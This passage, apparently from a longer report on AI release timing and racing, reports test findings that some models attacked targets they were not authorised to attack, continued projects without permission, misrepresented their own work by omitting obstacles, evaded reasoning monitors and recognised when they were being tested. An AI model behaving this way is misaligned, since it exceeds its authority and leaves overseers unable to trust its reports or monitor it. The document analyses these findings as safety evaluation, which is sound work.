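OpenAI also delayed finished products, or released them in stages. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, so the company had to strengthen the safeguards before release. Two days later, it gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and said that all paying ChatGPT users would get it over the coming days.

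A few days with selected customers is too short to reveal most rare or slow-acting faults. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public for longer, giving it to a handful of trusted organisations in April and releasing Fable 5, which had more safeguards, in June. That delay could protect people even if Anthropic learned nothing about the model from it, because the organisations had time to repair weaknesses in their software before attackers could use similar tools.

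In a new test for the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they went beyond the target they were allowed to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute found that, in a simulation, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks by tampering with software that the victims relied on. The tests covered different situations, so both results can be right. A developer that had run only the first test would have been too confident, however long it had spent on it.

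On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, and was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. It was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

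This is better evidence of caution than any safety rating, because OpenAI had a finished model and a planned date, and chose to miss the date over a fault that many customers might have tolerated. The original was due in October and the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned.

It is less clear that they received a safer product. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report, in which the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. It was also easier to trick into answering forbidden requests until OpenAI adjusted it, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. The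 quoted results compare GPT-6.2 only with GPT-6. The fair comparison is with GPT-6.1, since the delay was meant to improve on that model, and GPT-6.2 may well be much better than it.

GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz worries that such a model's good results may be misleading. If he is right, a developer could test for twice as long and learn little more, because the model would behave well throughout.

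The training pauses and the scrapped release apparently did OpenAI little commercial harm. Its revenue grew by about half in the quarter that contained both pauses, though a pause in training would mainly affect sales of later models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 arrived days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money. OpenAI said the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Holding back one version had evidently not left OpenAI far behind, but the fundraising and Anthropic's debut gave it a reason not to hold back the next.

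### When waiting adds risk

Some developers argue that releasing early is a safety measure, because people use a product in ways no tester thinks of. Like the case for frequent releases, this argument applies only to faults the developer can correct afterwards. A delay can also leave people with an older and worse product. ChatGPT's users had a flattering model until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, and more testing of GPT-5 would have kept them on the old model for longer.

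While searching for escape routes, OpenAI found a good example in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli had a flaw that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Its programmers had fixed the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they hadn't released a new version, so users kept running the faulty program for months.

The other argument is that a careful company should stay ahead so that a careless one doesn't set the pace. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it launches now and a 3% chance if it waits two months, while a careless rival's has a 20% chance. If waiting gives the rival a 10% chance of launching first, the overall risk falls to 4.7%. If it gives the rival a 30% chance, the overall risk rises to 8.1%. Waiting is worthwhile only if the rival's chance of launching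 first is below about 12%.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that this treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. Racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a company that hurries to stay ahead may create the danger it fears. Anthropic's restraint in 2022 didn't stop OpenAI from launching ChatGPT, which shows the limits of this reply. But Anthropic had not announced a pause that others could match, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think anyone was waiting for it.

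Every developer can also believe that it is the careful one. The highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index was a C+, so even the top-graded developer has a poor basis for claiming a duty to win.

By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support slowing down or pausing if others did too. According to the index, none of them offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such conditional promises can work if each firm quickly learns that the other has stopped. A halted training run is harder for rivals to see than a cancelled launch. OpenAI announced its own pauses, but a rival that doubted the announcements would have had no quick way to check them.
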